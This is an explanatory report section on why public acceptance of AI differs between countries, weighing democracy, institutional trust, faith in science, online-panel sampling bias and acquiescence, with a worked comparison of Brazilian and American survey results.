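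In *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, Kiss and Rosa-García (2025) reanalysed the Melbourne data using national averages. A country's score on a democracy index accounted for 49% of the variation between countries in how far people accept AI. Adding three measures of AI literacy (knowledge, confidence in using AI and training) raised this to 88%.

People who already like AI are more likely to try it, take a course in it and feel confident about it, so acceptance could be a cause of AI literacy as well as a result of it. Both are also measured with the same questionnaires, so if one country's online panel attracts enthusiasts, that country will score high on both, whatever the rest of its population thinks.

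Familiarity with AI also relates to attitudes differently among individuals than among countries. Pew Research Center found that in many countries, people who were well aware of AI were more likely to be excited about it. In South Korea in 2025, 39% of those who had heard a lot about AI were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. Yet in Australia, where more than half of people had heard a lot about AI by 2026, 53% were mainly concerned, the highest share АПН lists for any country.

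### Trust in government

People who trust their institutions may assume that someone competent will keep AI under control. Kiss and Rosa-García connect this idea to political systems, finding that people in less democratic countries accept and trust AI more. They suggest that people used to opaque decisions or to deferring to authority may object less to unexplained decisions by a machine.

Democracy accounts for part of the difference in attitudes between rich and poor countries. When Kiss and Rosa-García added the democracy score to their model, the advantage of emerging economies shrank by 35 to 40%. Applied to the 18-point gap in trust, that would be roughly six or seven points. The link between democracy and attitudes remained when they left out China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, and when they used democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom.

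When the model also included AI literacy, age, education and national income, the remaining advantage of emerging economies was small or statistically insignificant. This doesn't identify the cause, because less democratic countries also tend to be younger and poorer, and 47 countries are too few to separate differences that usually occur together. A democracy score also doesn't measure trust in government, since people can trust or distrust a government whether or not it is democratic.

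Rice and Wu examined trust directly, using Pew's questions about how much people trusted the government, the military, the news media, scientists and business leaders. A person who scored one point higher on the combined four-point scale was about ten percentage points more likely to call AI good for society. Even if the average Indian had scored one point higher than the average French person, this would account for only about a quarter of the 41-percentage-point gap between the two countries.

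Trust was a statistically significant predictor in 17 of the 20 economies. The three exceptions, India, Taiwan and South Korea, ranked first, third and fourth for favourable opinion.

Distrust may also make AI more attractive. Flanders and Nungsari point out that someone who considers officials corrupt or biased could see a machine as a fairer replacement. In their overall model, people with more confidence in the government than others in their country were sometimes less favourable to AI, after adjusting for their other answers. But in many countries, higher scores on a broader measure of whether institutions are honest and competent were associated with more favourable views of AI. If some people welcome AI because they trust institutions and others because they distrust them, simply comparing national trust levels will miss both effects.

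### Views of science

In the World Values Survey data, the best predictor of a person's opinion of AI is whether they think science and technology make the world better. This belief was among the leading predictors in all 24 countries, and a similar question was the strongest personal predictor in the 2019–20 data.

Faith in science doesn't explain the differences between countries. The group made up of Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco had the most favourable average opinion of AI of the three groups, but the lowest average faith in science. Within that group, people who believed in science were not clearly more favourable to AI than others.

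Flanders and Nungsari also trained a model on 23 countries and tested it on the one they had left out. They scored it by how often it would rank a randomly chosen supporter of AI above a randomly chosen critic, so guessing would score 50%. The average score was 65%, but it was below 55% in those four countries, where the beliefs that go with favourable views of AI elsewhere do little to predict who supports it.

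### Correlation and cause

National averages can differ because countries contain different kinds of people, or because similar people think differently in different places. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, describes a way to distinguish these two explanations. It first measures how much attitudes differ between countries, then adds individual traits to a statistical model to see how far the differences shrink. It also tests whether the same trait has different effects in different countries.

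The 2019–20 data allow a rough version of this test. Before any adjustment, which economy a person lived in explained 6.7% of the variation in opinion. After Rice and Wu adjusted for sex, age, education, religion, trust, views of science and exposure to science news, it explained 5.0%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that most of the national differences come from something other than these traits.

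All of this work is correlational. The democracy scores date from 2017, so AI is unlikely to have created the pattern by weakening democracy, but a third factor, such as rapid economic growth, could still influence both politics and attitudes.

Experiments could test some of the causes by randomly assigning people different versions of a question. Flanders and Nungsari propose describing the same AI system to everyone while varying who runs it, who profits and whether humans oversee it. If trust in government matters, naming the government as the operator should raise support most among people who trust the government. Running the experiment in several countries could show whether the same change has the same effect everywhere, though researchers cannot randomly assign a country's income or political system.

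Survey experiments that compare public attitudes to AI across countries are rare. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 works on public attitudes to AI and found that 10.4% compared countries and 12.4% used survey experiments. If the two features were unrelated, about three of the works would have both.

### People whom online panels miss

Online panels in poorer countries reach few people who are poor, rural or offline, and people who are less educated or less often online tend to be more concerned about AI. In Pew's 2025 survey, 52% of Greeks who were online less often were mainly concerned, compared with 20% of those online almost constantly. A panel made up only of constant users would have greatly understated concern in Greece.

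The size of the error depends on how many people are missing and how different they are:

error = share of people missing × (result among people reached − result among people missing)

If a panel can't reach 40% of adults, and 55% of those it reaches trust AI compared with 35% of the rest, the published figure will be eight points too high (40% of the 20-point difference). For this error to explain the whole 18-point gap in the Melbourne study, trust among the people the panel missed would have to be 45 points lower than among those it reached, at about 12%. That seems too extreme, but an error of several points is plausible.

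The Melbourne study's online samples probably contained unusually many AI users. In that study, 80% of people in emerging economies said they used AI regularly. More than a year later, Gallup surveyed random samples in 37 countries, several of them rich, and found that a median of only 43% had ever used it. The two surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

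Kiss and Rosa-García warn that online panels may select different kinds of people in different countries, but they do not estimate the effect. Nobody seems to have published such an estimate for attitudes to AI. Producing one would require asking an online panel and a random sample the same questions at the same time in several poorer countries.

### The tendency to agree

Acquiescence inflates the results of questions that ask people whether they agree. If a share *a* of respondents agree with anything, and a share *T* of the others truly agree, then

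published share = a + (1 − a) × T

If half of people truly agree with a statement, but 10% agree with every statement whatever their views, a survey will report 55% agreement. If such automatic agreement is more common in Asia than in Europe, Asians will look more enthusiastic about AI than they are.

Ipsos's 2025 figures limit how much acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, can explain. In Asia-Pacific, 67% saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products, compared with 46% in Europe. If acquiescence alone accounted for this gap, and no Europeans acquiesced, about 39% of Asia-Pacific respondents would have to agree with everything. They would also agree that AI makes them nervous. Since 52% in each region said it did, only about 21% of the remaining Asia-Pacific respondents could be nervous. Acquiescence could therefore explain the whole gap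 in perceived benefits only if these remaining respondents were much less nervous than Europeans.

The net score, excited minus nervous, is less affected by acquiescence because people who agree with everything add equally to both sides and can only pull the score towards zero. Acquiescence alone therefore can't explain Asia-Pacific's score of +13 or Europe's of −10, though this assumes that habitual agreers treat both statements alike.

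None of the cross-country studies measures acquiescence directly. Pollsters could measure it by giving half the respondents an opposite statement, such as "AI products have more drawbacks than benefits", and comparing how many people agree with each version.

### Brazil

Brazil is among the most optimistic countries in Public First's survey, but АПН reports that 52% of Brazilians in Pew Research Center's 2026 survey were more concerned than excited about AI. The figure is credible because Pew reported a similar share, about half, in 2025.

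The two results are compatible because someone can be concerned about AI in daily life and still expect it to improve society. If the 48% who were not mainly concerned all expected AI to improve society, and two-thirds of the rest expected it to do harm, the net score would be about +13.

A comparison with the United States shows why the questions are probably not the whole explanation.

| | Sample | Question | Brazil | United States |
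|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2019–20 | Random, by phone | Is AI good or bad for society? | 55% good | 56% good |
| Pew, 2026 | Random | More concerned or more excited? | 52% mainly concerned | 52% mainly concerned |
| Ipsos, 2025 | Online panel | Do AI products make you excited? Nervous? | 57% excited, 46% nervous | 38% excited, 64% nervous |
| Public First, 2026 | Probably an online panel | Will AI make society better or worse? | Among the most positive | Net score of −9 |

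In random samples, Brazilians and Americans answered almost identically on each of two quite different questions, but in surveys that used or probably used online panels, Brazilians were much more positive than Americans, again on two different questions. If Public First's question simply produced more hopeful answers than Pew's, it should have done so in both countries.

Differences in sampling may help explain why attitudes to AI appear to vary between countries. An American panel can draw on nearly the whole population, while Ipsos warns that its Brazilian sample leans towards the more connected part of the public.

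Education is unlikely to be the main difference between the samples. In the 2019–20 survey, better-educated Brazilians were no more favourable to AI than others, so over-representing them would not have raised the result. The people who join Brazilian panels may instead be unusually comfortable with technology, or education may have had more influence on attitudes to AI since chatbots arrived.

Pew's interview method is a less likely cause. Pew interviewed Brazilians face to face in 2025, and people generally give more positive answers to an interviewer than on a screen. That would make Pew's Brazilian results too positive rather than too negative.

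Other explanations are possible. The earliest of the four surveys took place before ChatGPT's release, and Brazilians may since have become both more hopeful about society and more concerned about daily life. Both random samples come from Pew, so they could share a weakness. Translation could also matter if the Portuguese word for "concerned" is milder than the English one, but that would not explain why Brazilians and Americans also agreed on whether AI was good for society.

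Brazil's optimism also appears in other work. Voronoi's *How 21 Countries View Artificial Intelligence* summarises a 2024 report in which India, Kenya and Brazil had the highest shares of people with a "very positive" view of AI. Counting only the strongest answer favours countries where people readily choose the ends of a scale, so this result does little to show whether Brazilians are more optimistic about AI.

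A pollster could separate the explanations by asking both questions of an online panel and a random sample in both Brazil and the United States in the same month. If Brazilians were more hopeful than Americans only in the online panels, the difference would come from how people were sampled. If they were more hopeful in both kinds of sample, but only on Public First's question, Brazilians would really combine high hopes for society with widespread concern about AI in daily life.
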